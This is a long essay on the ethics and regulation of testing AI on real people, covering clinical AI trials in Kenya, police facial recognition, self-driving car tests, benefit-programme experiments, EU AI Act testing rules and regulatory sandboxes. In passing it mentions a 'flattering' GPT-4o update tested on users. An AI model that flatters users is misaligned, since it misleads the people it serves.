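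Korom and colleagues, who include staff of Penda and OpenAI, call this a quality improvement study. It had most of the Hastings Center's signs of research, including random assignment, a new tool, and outside researchers and funding, both from OpenAI. Despite the label, Penda put the study through ethics review. The ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, a health charity based in Nairobi, approved it, and Kenya's national research commission licensed it. The Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County also approved it.

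Patients had much less say. Korom and colleagues included only people who had agreed to Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and the use of records in research without the patient's name. The committee did not require separate consent for the study because patients would receive the same care during the rollout whether or not anyone studied it, and because the researchers used routine data. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended, and none did.

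The committee took the rollout for granted and considered only whether studying it added any risk. That is fair up to a point, since Penda was free to introduce the tool without measuring anything. But Penda had also set up the rollout as an experiment, in which chance decided whether a patient's clinician had AI help. In 22% of the eligible visits, the patient had not agreed to the general form. The researchers left those visits out of the analysis, but refusing had no effect on whether the patient's clinician had the tool.

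AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians who did not have it, so researchers could see what it would have told them. One of those clinicians saw a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool produced several red warnings, which the clinician could not see, and the patient died. In the group with access to the tool, an infant with fever and low oxygen died early in the rollout, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. They found no case where its advice had caused harm.

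The young adult received Penda's usual care, so it would be unfair to say that the study killed them. Around 40% of visits in the usual-care group ended with a red warning unresolved, so nobody could have treated every hidden warning as an emergency. But hiding a warning is harmless only when there is little reason to believe it. Before approving a silent period, a board should ask who will review the hidden warnings, how soon, and which ones are serious enough to pass on.

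### The same tool, with consent

Four days after the rollout ended, a second study of AI Consult began enrolling patients at Penda's clinics. Its sponsor, the global health nonprofit PATH (2025), had announced it in March as a randomized controlled trial. The Gates Foundation paid for it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

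In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues again assigned the tool to clinicians at random. This time, research assistants asked patients for written consent before the consultation, and the clinicians had to consent too. Of 10,913 eligible patients, only 322 (about 3%) declined, so asking for consent was evidently practical in these clinics.

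Asking for consent also had drawbacks. The trial needed staff to do it, and it left out people who needed emergency treatment at once and those too impaired to consent, who may have the most to gain or lose from a warning. Because the researchers assigned clinicians rather than patients, someone who declined presumably still saw a clinician with the tool switched on or off. Consent in a trial like this gives patients control over their data and a chance to ask questions, but it does not let them choose their treatment unless the clinic also offers a different clinician.

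Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference, though they could not rule out a modest benefit. Experts again rated the AI group's notes more highly, but they considered 42 of 1,000 red warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. So during Penda's earlier rollout, nobody could have honestly told patients which group was better to be in. That uncertainty makes random assignment fair, but patients might also want to know about it.

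An American clinic might be able to run the Penda study without any review. NIH explains that decision-support software is not a medical device if it advises a professional who can independently check the basis for its advice, and if it does not analyse images or certain other signals. AI Consult gives a reason with each warning, so it might not count as a device. In that case, if the clinic also paid for the study itself, neither the FDA's rules nor the Common Rule would apply.

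### What WHO recommends

On 21 September 2026, WHO announced a report for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers (WHO, 2026). Its clearest recommendation is that an ethics committee should review any research with human participants on AI health tools meant to be used directly on people or to influence their behaviour. WHO acknowledges that companies may call such research "product improvement" and never submit it for review.

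WHO wants consent forms to state in plain language that AI is central to the study. The forms should also name the outside companies involved, state whether those companies will see the data or train other models on it, and give the AI's known risks, such as its error rate. If the data can't be erased afterwards, participants should know that before they agree. WHO does not insist that researchers explain how an algorithm reaches its conclusions, since doctors test many medicines whose workings nobody fully understands. Penda's general form gave too little information by WHO's standard, because a patient could agree to it without learning about AI Consult or OpenAI.

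Committees should also ask for better evidence before a trial begins. A model that does well on old records may do no better than ordinary care, so WHO suggests requiring further evidence, such as a small proof-of-concept study. Researchers should recruit a varied group of people instead of those who most resemble the training data, and tell the committee about any biases and security problems they know of.

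WHO's most useful criticism is that committees examine a plan before the study starts, while many of AI's risks appear later. The repeat reviews that should catch those risks often do not happen because committees lack the resources. Penda, for example, kept adjusting the tool's instructions and warning thresholds during the first month of live use because clinicians were complaining about needless alerts. A committee that reviewed only the January version would not have reviewed the version that most patients encountered.

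Many committee members are volunteers with little knowledge of AI, so WHO wants funders, journals, regulators and the bodies that control access to health data to share the work. It also suggests joint reviews for studies that cross borders. It offers these proposals as a starting point and says little about how a committee could make an unwilling company comply.

### Live facial recognition in London

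Police who scan a crowd cannot ask everyone in it for consent, as a clinic can ask its patients. Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live facial recognition. Cameras scanned the face of everyone who passed, software compared the faces with a watchlist, and officers decided whether to stop the people it matched. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials and published an independent report in July 2019.

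Fussey and Murray objected that the Met had confused a trial with a police operation. The Met said it was testing the technology, but the watchlists contained people the police wanted, and a match could end in an arrest. Someone might be willing to help researchers test a camera but not agree to a police identity check, while someone else might support the policing but object to being an experimental subject. The Met had also planned to focus much more on measuring how well the equipment worked than on finding out whether it was worth using.

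The Met put up signs, handed out leaflets and said that officers would not regard people as suspicious merely for avoiding the cameras. In Romford in January 2019, officers stopped a man who had covered his face. He argued with them, and they fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. Avoiding the cameras could therefore itself lead to trouble with the police. The signs were also of little use to people who were already on camera when they read them.

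The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. Fussey and Murray found that officers had confirmed only eight of 42 matches as correct. The Met preferred to say that the system wrongly flagged about one in every thousand faces. Both figures can be true, because the Met's measures how likely a passer-by is to be flagged by mistake, while Fussey and Murray's measures how far an officer can trust a match. The second matters more to a person the officer has just stopped.

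Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition in London, thought it highly possible that a court would find the trials unlawful. No court ruled on them, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over similar deployments, even though these had been called a pilot. The judges held that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex.

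Police can measure the accuracy of facial recognition with people who have agreed to help. The National Physical Laboratory later did this for the Met and South Wales Police, recruiting about 400 volunteers to find out how often the system recognized people and whether this varied by sex or ethnicity. Finding out whether the cameras reduce crime is harder and probably requires a trial on real streets. A police force running such a trial should at least say what result would count as failure and when the trial will end. The Met moved to regular use in 2020, and in 2025 it began another pilot, in Croydon, with cameras fixed to street furniture instead of vans. Residents could reasonably ask the Met what findings would lead it to remove them.

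### Automated vehicles on public roads

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Uber employed the operator behind the wheel, and a passenger can decline a ride, but nobody had asked pedestrians on that road to consent to the test.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking so that it would not interfere with Uber's own system. The company relied on the operator to step in, but she was watching a video on her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number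 of operators in each car from two to one.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures, Arizona's poor oversight and, in part, Herzberg's decision to cross there. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a safety plan, and have experts evaluate it, before allowing a test. Review boards do something similar for medical research. In 2017, a competent reviewer could have asked how the car would respond to a person in the middle of the road, and who would notice if the only operator looked away.

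Supporters of road testing point out that human drivers are involved in about 40,000 deaths a year in the United States, and that delaying tests delays safer cars. They are right that simulators and closed tracks cannot reproduce everything people do on a street. This is a good reason to allow road tests, but a company should still finish the simulations first and keep a second operator.

In June 2025 Tesla began offering invited customers rides in self-driving cars in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat. The riders had chosen to take part, but other road users had not. Texas did not yet require a state permit for such cars, although its legislators had just passed a law to introduce one.

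### What a government may test on claimants

People can sometimes avoid a street where a test is running, but someone who depends on disability payments has no other government to apply to. Yet the Common Rule exempts research on "public benefit or service programs" from most of its protections if a federal agency conducts, supports or approves the study. The research may examine how people apply, how the programme might change, or how much it pays. The agency must list the project publicly before it starts, but the exemption requires neither consent nor review by a board, and it sets no limit on risk.

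A government could therefore run the benefits chatbot trial without asking claimants for their consent. It could use an AI model to decide whose application officials read first. It could also test a model that flags suspected fraud, and hold back the flagged payments while someone checks them. Claimants would keep their rights under other laws, including the right to appeal and protection against discrimination. A separate federal law forbids the health department to fund an experiment that it or a court finds dangerous to participants' well-being, unless the participants consent in writing. But the department or a court would first have to find the danger, and nobody is obliged to look for it as a review board would.

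The case for the exemption resembles Michelle Meyer's argument about A/B tests. Legislators can change a benefit for everyone without asking claimants' permission, so it would be odd to let a review board stop them from trying the change on a few people first. Unlike review boards, elected officials also answer to voters. This argument is persuasive for a change such as a shorter application form, but less so where the government would hesitate to impose the change on everyone or where the people affected have little political influence.

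An approved experiment can harm many people. In 2018, with federal permission, Arkansas began an experiment that required some recipients of Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to report 80 hours of work or similar activity a month. More than 18,000 people lost their cover before a federal judge halted the project in March 2019, finding that officials had not properly considered the loss of coverage. Consent was not part of the decision. The project did not involve AI, but an agency could test an automated eligibility system under the same powers.

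In January 2026 Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, started one such test, a six-year trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Only a clinician can refuse approval, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they gain when patients go without treatment. The exemption explicitly names the legal power Medicare is using. To avoid the trial, a patient would have to leave the traditional programme, move to another state or do without the treatments included in the trial.

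### New technology as a social experiment

The Belmont commission left "social experimentation" for others to address, and one of the fullest accounts of it comes from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to know its benefits and risks. He argues that introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. He asks whether that experiment is acceptable, because nobody can yet know whether the technology itself is, and lists 16 conditions for deciding.

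Several of his conditions deal with how much anyone can foresee. Under these, developers should first learn what they can by other means, then start small and expand deliberately. Small trials limit the damage but miss rare harms. If a system seriously hurts one person in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of seriously hurting nobody. So it makes sense to expand in steps and keep monitoring after each one, as medicine does with new drugs.

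Van de Poel also wants experimenters to be able and willing to stop. Willingness is harder to secure, because by the time problems appear a company may have investors and a city may have a contract. It is best to write the stopping rule beforehand and give someone other than the experimenters the power to apply it. For the weekly check on the benefits chatbot, the rule might be to stop if more than two in 100 answers give a wrong deadline.

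Harm should be reversible, or the experimenter should compensate for it. A benefits office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it can't undo an eviction that results. A trial could therefore require the office to keep paying until a person has checked the AI's decision. Risks and benefits should also be shared fairly, with extra protection for vulnerable people. A city that tests fraud detection only on welfare claimants, and never on business subsidies, would have trouble meeting that condition.

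One objection to the framework is that it makes nearly everything an experiment, including a new bus timetable. Another is that van de Poel does not say how much weight each condition carries, so an official could meet only the easy ones and declare the test ethical. The framework works better as a set of questions for an independent reviewer than as a form the experimenter fills in alone.

### Whether collective approval can replace consent

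Van de Poel asks that democratically legitimate bodies approve an experiment, and that the people affected know about it, can influence it and can withdraw. He does not think every one of them must consent, because a single resident could then veto an experiment that everyone else wanted.

Societies already accept collective approval for some risks, such as letting learner drivers practise on public roads without each pedestrian's consent. People tolerate this because the risk is small and widely shared, the law requires supervision and insurance, and most of those who make the rules face the same risk as pedestrians. A well-supervised trial of self-driving cars could meet the same standard. Uber's trial in Arizona did not, because the state had welcomed the cars without examining how the company would keep people safe.

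It is often unclear whose approval counts. In August 2023 a California state commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their driverless taxi services in San Francisco. The commission had the legal authority to do this, but city officials objected, and people in San Francisco bore the risk. Less than two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path, and the state suspended Cruise's permits.

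Approval can also be too general to mean much. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed a measure that lets the police use new surveillance technology for a year before they must submit a policy for it to the city's elected supervisors. They approved of testing in principle, without knowing which tools the police would try or on whom. The terms of service that Facebook relied on for its experiment on users' emotions had the same defect.

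Individual consent does not always protect people in field trials. Linnet Taylor, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes urban "living labs" that offer families rent-free housing in return for serving as subjects in a permanent marketing experiment. The families agree to this, but a family that could not otherwise afford a home is hardly free to leave. An outside body with the power to reject the whole arrangement would protect them better than asking for their consent again.

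Even so, a majority can vote to put the risk on other people. Collective approval should therefore replace individual consent only when organisers cannot practically ask each person, as on a road, and only alongside independent review. A benefits office can ask for consent on its application screen and let anyone who declines deal with a human. When it cannot offer that choice, it should at least give claimants' own representatives a say in the trial.

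In 2023, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, on real applications. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that the city had first consulted outside experts, tested the model for bias and put it to a council that represents benefit recipients. The council opposed it, but the city went ahead. During the pilot, the city found that the model was still biased and did no better than its caseworkers, and abandoned it. The city deserves credit for stopping, but it treated the council's refusal as advice it could override.

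## Regulatory sandboxes and the law on real-world AI testing

Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could only advise the city against testing Smart Check, but a regulator that runs a sandbox can stop a test. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the EU AI Act defines an AI sandbox as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority". Companies can use the sandbox to develop and test a new system for a limited time under supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions.

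The company gets advice on the law while it can still change the product. In some schemes it also gets relief from rules or fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* adds that sandboxes can bring products to market sooner, which helps small firms most. The regulator learns how a technology works before it has to enforce rules on it. The public gets some assurance that someone tried the product in real conditions before general sale, but this mostly benefits later customers, while the people in the test meet the product's faults first.

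Supervision by a regulator is different from ethics review. A review board can turn down a legal study because the knowledge isn't worth the risk to participants. A sandbox regulator mainly checks whether the product can comply with the law, and may also have a duty to help it succeed. Article 57 of the AI Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, lists faster access to the EU market among the aims of a sandbox and requires authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI". Officials who have spent a year helping a company design its test may not be the best people to judge whether the test is fair, though they have expertise in the product and the law that most review boards lack.

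### Which tests the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. The Act's text, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, limits this exemption: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the latest amendments kept this paragraph. A company can therefore test a hiring tool on old applications without the Act applying, but not on people currently applying for jobs.

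Whether the Common Rule covers a test depends on who funds it and whether its purpose is generalizable knowledge. The AI Act applies mainly according to where the test takes place and how risky the system is, so a company cannot avoid it by describing a trial as product improvement. The Act separately excludes systems that exist only for scientific research, which could exempt some university experiments.

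The detailed rules on real-world tests, in Articles 60 and 61, apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include many tools for hiring, education, credit, policing and deciding who gets public benefits. A chatbot that only explains benefits to claimants would probably not count, because it does not help an authority decide their cases. A general chatbot wouldn't usually count either, so these articles would probably not have required OpenAI to ask for anyone's consent before testing its flattering GPT-4o update. Many of the live experiments described earlier would fall outside both the EU's consent rule and the American one.

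The EU changed some of the Act's dates shortly before much of it took effect. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made them law from 27 July 2026. Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to get at least one national sandbox running, a year longer than before. The main duties on high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

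### The conditions of Article 60

A company that wants to test a high-risk system on people outside a sandbox must first write a testing plan and send it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The authority must approve both the plan and the test. But if it does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the silence as approval unless national law rules that out, according to *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

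This is a weak point, because an overworked authority can approve a risky test by not reading the plan. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, lists a shortage of capacity as one of three main challenges for the related sandbox scheme, along with coordination and attracting companies (*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, 2025). In the United States, by contrast, a review board's silence never counts as approval.

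The company must also register the test in an EU database. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems*, the entry contains an identification number, contact details, a short description of the system, a summary of the plan and a notice if the test has stopped, but need not include the results. Under Article 71 of the Act, only the authorities can see the entry unless the company agrees to publish it. Registration therefore helps regulators keep track of tests, but is little help to a journalist or participant who wants to look one up.

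The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee it. The company must be based in the EU or have a representative there, and must protect any data it sends abroad. If another organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, uses the system during the test, the two must agree in writing who is responsible for what.

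Article 60 requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. It doesn't mention poverty, while the Common Rule requires extra safeguards for economically disadvantaged people. Someone who has been unemployed for two years is vulnerable in a hiring test for reasons unrelated to age or disability.

It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is one of the best conditions in the article, because it forces the company to plan for the system being wrong. If something serious goes wrong, the company must report it and fix the problem, or else suspend or end the test. The authority can also inspect without warning and stop the test. The company remains liable for damage under ordinary law, but the Act does not require it to buy insurance or set up a compensation fund.

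Article 60 of the Act leaves in place any ethical review that other EU or national law requires, but the Act does not create an ethics committee for these tests. A clinical study of an AI medical device needs ethical review under the EU's medical device rules, while a test of a hiring or credit tool may need none. China, by contrast, requires ethics review for some AI projects.

The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to more products and added Article 60a for others, including cars, aircraft and machinery. Member states can choose whether to allow tests under Article 60a. If they do, the company and the authority must agree on a plan, so a test cannot go ahead just because the authority has not replied. Unlike Article 60, Article 60a does not require tests to be registered or the AI's decisions to be reversible. Leaving out reversibility is understandable for cars, since nobody can reverse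 a collision, but there is no similar justification for leaving out registration.

Article 60a keeps the consent requirement, but this would not help pedestrians much. The Act defines a subject of a test as someone who "participates" in it. That definition covers a passenger in a trial of a self-driving car, but probably not a woman crossing the road in front of it.

### What people must be told

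Article 61 requires the company to get consent before a person takes part, after giving them information that is concise, clear, relevant and understandable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, the company must explain:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience that taking part may cause
- the conditions of the test, including how long the person's part in it will last
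- the person's rights, including the right to refuse or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason and without suffering for it
- how to ask for the system's prediction, recommendation or decision to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's identification number, and whom to contact for more information

The company must date and document the consent and give the person a copy, which is far better than burying a sentence in the terms of service. But the list refers to "inconvenience", whereas an American consent form must describe foreseeable risks. It also does not explicitly require the company to state the system's known error rate or whether anyone will pay for harm. A good authority would ask for both before approving the plan.

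A person who withdraws from a test can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but withdrawal doesn't undo what the company has already done. Consent to the test is separate from consent to the use of personal data, as the European Commission's *Recital 141* explains, so the company still needs a lawful basis for handling the data.

The one exception to consent is for law enforcement. Police can test a system without asking people if asking would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on those people, and the police must delete their data afterwards. London's facial recognition trials would have failed the first of these conditions if EU law of this kind had applied, because officers stopped people whom the software matched. Police could instead run the cameras without acting on any matches, provided that the Act's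 separate limits on police facial recognition allow it. The public may find it hard to check whether police are following these rules, because police tests go into a non-public part of the database.

### What changes inside a sandbox

Joining a sandbox probably does not free a company from asking for consent, even though the headings of Articles 60 and 61 refer to tests "outside" sandboxes. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76*, authorities must check that real-world tests inside a sandbox comply with Article 60. They can relax only the time limit and the protection of people vulnerable because of age or disability. Consent is not one of these exceptions, so an EU regulator apparently cannot waive it for an ordinary company, whereas an American review board sometimes can.

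It is odd that authorities can relax the protection of vulnerable people at all. The European Commission's *Article 58* partly compensates by requiring the authority and the company to agree on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights before any real-world test in a sandbox. Those safeguards could protect children and disabled people just as well, but only if officials insist on them.

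Some rules apply only inside a sandbox. The authority gives the company guidance and agrees a plan with it. If the test involves personal data, the data protection authority must help supervise it. At the end, the company receives a report that it can use as evidence that its product complies with the Act. The public can read that report only if both the company and the authority agree, but authorities must publish their annual reports or summaries of them.

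A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaching the AI Act. The same can apply to other laws if the regulators responsible for them helped to supervise the test. People harmed by the test can still sue.

Article 59 also lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, without new consent, to develop certain systems in the public interest. The permitted fields include health, transport and public services, so a system for finding disease in old hospital scans might qualify, but a supermarket's hiring tool would not. The company must show that anonymous or artificial data would not be enough, and the work must not lead to decisions affecting the people whose data it uses.

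The Act left many practical details for the Commission to settle. The Commission's draft rules for sandboxes would give small companies free access and require each plan to set out aims, timelines and safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules were still in draft in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them (EDPS, 2026).

### A hiring tool tried on real applicants

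Suppose a company has built a tool that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain with 1,000 applicants for 50 jobs agrees to try it. The Act classifies as high-risk any tool that filters job applications, so the company sends the authority a plan, registers the test and signs an agreement with the supermarket. Each applicant then receives the information required by Article 61 and chooses whether to take part.

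Applicants can refuse to take part in the test, and the supermarket may not penalize them for refusing. A form that accepted only applicants who agreed to the test would break this rule, and so would a recruiter who marked down those who refused. The supermarket needs to offer another way to apply, which in practice means having a person read the application.

Even so, someone could miss out on the job because they refused. Suppose 900 people agree and 100 refuse. The recruiters now have a ranking of 900 candidates and 100 unread applications. If they fill most of the interviews from the top of the ranking, those who refused will lose out, although nobody meant to punish them. The supermarket could prevent this by reserving a tenth of the interviews for them and not telling interviewers which applicants had refused. The authority should ask for an arrangement like this in the plan, because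 Article 61 states the right without explaining how to protect it when people are competing for the same jobs.

Some applicants will also agree because they fear that refusing will make them look uncooperative. European data protection regulators have long doubted that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, and a person who badly needs work is in much the same position. Keeping applicants' answers from recruiters, and telling applicants so, would help.

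Suppose the tool ranks a woman 840th and the supermarket rejects her. She can withdraw, have her data deleted and ask for someone to read her application without considering the score. But if the supermarket has already hired 50 other people, a second reading will not get her the job. To make the decision reversible in practice, the supermarket should hold back its offers for a week or so while rejected applicants ask for a review.

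If many rejected applicants delete their data, it also becomes harder to tell whether the tool marked down women or older people. The company could reduce this problem by checking for bias early and keeping only totals that identify nobody.

A silent test would avoid most of these difficulties. Recruiters would read all 1,000 applications as usual, the tool would score only the applications of people who had consented, and nobody at the supermarket would see the scores until it had filled the jobs. Neither refusing nor getting a wrong score would then hurt anyone's chances. The company could learn how often the tool agreed with the recruiters and whether it was biased, but not whether it finds good workers whom recruiters overlook, because the supermarket would never hire those people. The company would need a live test to learn that, but it should run the silent one first.

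American applicants have no comparable federal right to refuse a private company's test. Some states offer limited protection. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a video interview, but the law does not guarantee that applicants who refuse can compete for the job another way.

### Utah, Texas and proposals in Congress

American sandboxes mostly relax rules. Utah's 2024 AI law lets a state office agree to reduce or suspend penalties and requirements for a company that wants to test a product. The company must show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that the likely benefits may outweigh the risks, and that it will limit the scale of the test and watch for harm.

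The law does not generally require research-style consent or ethics review. In Doctronic's prescription pilot, for example, Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. A separate Utah rule requires members of licensed professions to disclose when a person is dealing with generative AI in a sensitive matter such as medical advice. But it doesn't require anyone to tell patients that they are part of a trial for which the state has set aside its usual rules, which they might well want to know.

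Compensation in Utah depends on the agreement, which can specify when the company must repay users. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI, so an injured patient would at least have someone to claim against. The state should require such insurance of every company that tests a medical AI on patients.

Texas has had a sandbox law since January 2026. A company can test a system for up to 36 months, and the state may not punish it for breaking a rule the programme has waived. The company must describe the product's likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and plan how to deal with any harm. It must also report every quarter on performance, risks and feedback from the people affected. The programme cannot waive the law's central bans, such as those on AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

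Texas does not require consent, an ethics committee or a compensation fund for these tests. Government agencies and health care providers must tell people when they are dealing with AI, and the sandbox cannot remove that duty. Asking for consumers' feedback is useful, but the feedback reaches the state after the harm has happened, and people who don't know they are in a test may not think to complain.

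At the federal level, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended sandboxes in which companies could quickly try out AI tools and share the results. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total, which is long enough that a waiver becomes hard to distinguish from an exemption. Applicants would have to identify risks and explain how they would reduce them. The bill relies on these plans and on notices to consumers. It would not require informed consent or ethics review, or create a compensation fund.

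### Britain's sandboxes

The UK has several sandboxes that touch on AI, and most offer advice or supervision without suspending the law. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, lets companies try AI on real customers under its usual rules. These customers have stronger protection than in most AI sandboxes because they can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to compensate them.

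When the authority planned its sandbox in 2015, it considered allowing tests only on customers who had given informed consent, and compared this with clinical trials. It also considered making companies prove that they could repay every loss. It preferred to decide disclosure, protection and compensation case by case. This approach is sensible for a budgeting app, but it makes the safeguards depend on how well officials judge each case.

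In October 2025 the government proposed going further with an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test products in fields such as health care and transport with particular rules relaxed. Companies would need a licence, and breaking its terms could end the test and lead to a fine. The government said it would not relax consumer protection, safety rules, workers' rights or fundamental rights. The proposal did not require consent, notice to everyone affected, ethics review or a compensation fund for every test. Research on NHS patients would normally need an ethics committee anyway, but a test of an AI legal adviser or a delivery robot might not.

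### Whether strict rules for tests backfire

The case for lighter conditions is that companies can avoid strict ones by not testing. The AI Act does not oblige the company with the hiring tool to run a trial on real applicants. The company could test the tool on old applications, check for itself that the tool meets the Act's requirements, and start selling it. Employers would then have to tell applicants about the tool, but the Act would not give applicants a right to refuse it, even though they could have refused to take part in a six-month trial.

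The EU's new timetable makes this worse. Until 2 December 2027, a company that tests a hiring tool is supposed to prepare a plan and get consent, while one that sells the tool without testing it this way does not yet have to meet the main high-risk requirements. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also delayed until then, so a company might argue that Article 60 does not bind it yet either. A tool put on the market before that date can generally stay on sale without meeting the main high-risk requirements until the company significantly changes its design. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but a company in a hurry has a reason to skip the test.

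This resembles Michelle Meyer's complaint that people object to comparing two policies but not to imposing either one untested. Her argument is a good reason to worry about a law that is stricter on tests than on releases, but that doesn't mean the tests should drop consent. The EU could instead require companies to show evidence from real-world trials before they sell the riskiest systems. Asking for consent also seems to be less of a burden than companies sometimes suggest, since very few patients declined in the second study at Penda's clinics.

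Utah has attracted several medical pilots under its looser rules. This shows that companies like the terms, but it is little evidence of whether patients are safer than they would have been without the pilots. Relaxing a rule also does not remove the danger it was meant to prevent. If Doctronic's AI renews a drug that a patient should have stopped taking, the patient bears the injury, while the company gains experience and, if the pilot succeeds, a product to sell in other states.

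More sandboxes are likely. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a recommendation to member states on sandboxes in general, not just for AI. The proposal is non-binding, but *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) argues that it is a quiet attempt to simplify rules from the bottom up and could help build a shared European culture of innovation. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) is less optimistic and describes the AI Act itself as a space for "perpetual experimentation". Both may be right, because a test can teach a regulator a great deal while leaving the people tested with little protection.

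Regulators could reduce the burden on companies without reducing that protection. They could decide within days on a silent test whose results affect nobody, and a company could submit the same documents to several regulators. If a test could harm someone's health or cause them to lose a job or a benefit, the regulator should have to approve it explicitly, and people should be able to refuse without losing the service. The company should also carry insurance. The right to sue is of limited use to a rejected job applicant because she would have to prove that she would have got the job if a person had read her application.

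## Who should review AI tests: ethics boards, companies or regulators

To protect the people in an AI test, a reviewer must be able to see the plan before the test starts, judge the risk, demand changes, refuse permission, and check on the test while it runs. The Zurich ethics committee could not refuse permission, so the researchers running the Reddit test could treat its concerns as advice. The EU's market surveillance authorities have all five powers on paper, but in some cases a test counts as approved if they don't respond.

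### University boards

An IRB has most of these powers and can also halt a study it has approved. Its follow-up is less consistent. It must re-review riskier studies at least once a year, though a chatbot can change several times between reviews. Since the 2018 revision of the Common Rule, it has generally not had to re-review minimal-risk studies.

Many boards also find it hard to judge AI tests. USENIX Security, a leading conference on computer security, warns researchers that IRBs are not expected to understand the field well, and that a board's approval does not settle whether a study was ethical. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) quotes this warning and recommends that conferences recruit their own ethics reviewers. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) says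 that boards reviewing research on large datasets focus mostly on privacy and give little priority to discrimination.

Stanford University created a second body, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider harm to society, which an IRB must set aside. It asks AI researchers who apply for certain Stanford grants to explain how their project could hurt people outside the study and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines reads the answers and can ask for changes, and the university releases the money only when the process is complete. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the scheme, reported in 2021 that it had handled 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered their survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

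That is a good result for a new review requirement, but it rests on the researchers' own opinions and cannot show that anyone was safer. The scheme also depends on Stanford's control of the grant, which gives it no power over a company that pays for its own tests.

### Committees inside companies and governments

Some companies have set up review boards that resemble IRBs. Microsoft's research division has one, and its scientists cite the board's approval in their papers. Google DeepMind has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, chaired and staffed by outside academics, according to the company's papers. That makes it more independent than most internal committees, although it still belongs to the company whose studies it reviews.

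These committees mainly handle studies that scientists hope to publish. Product tests usually go through a different process, in which reviewers have had less success. Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tried an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. A board that learns of a test afterwards lacks the first of the five powers, and without it the other four are of little use.

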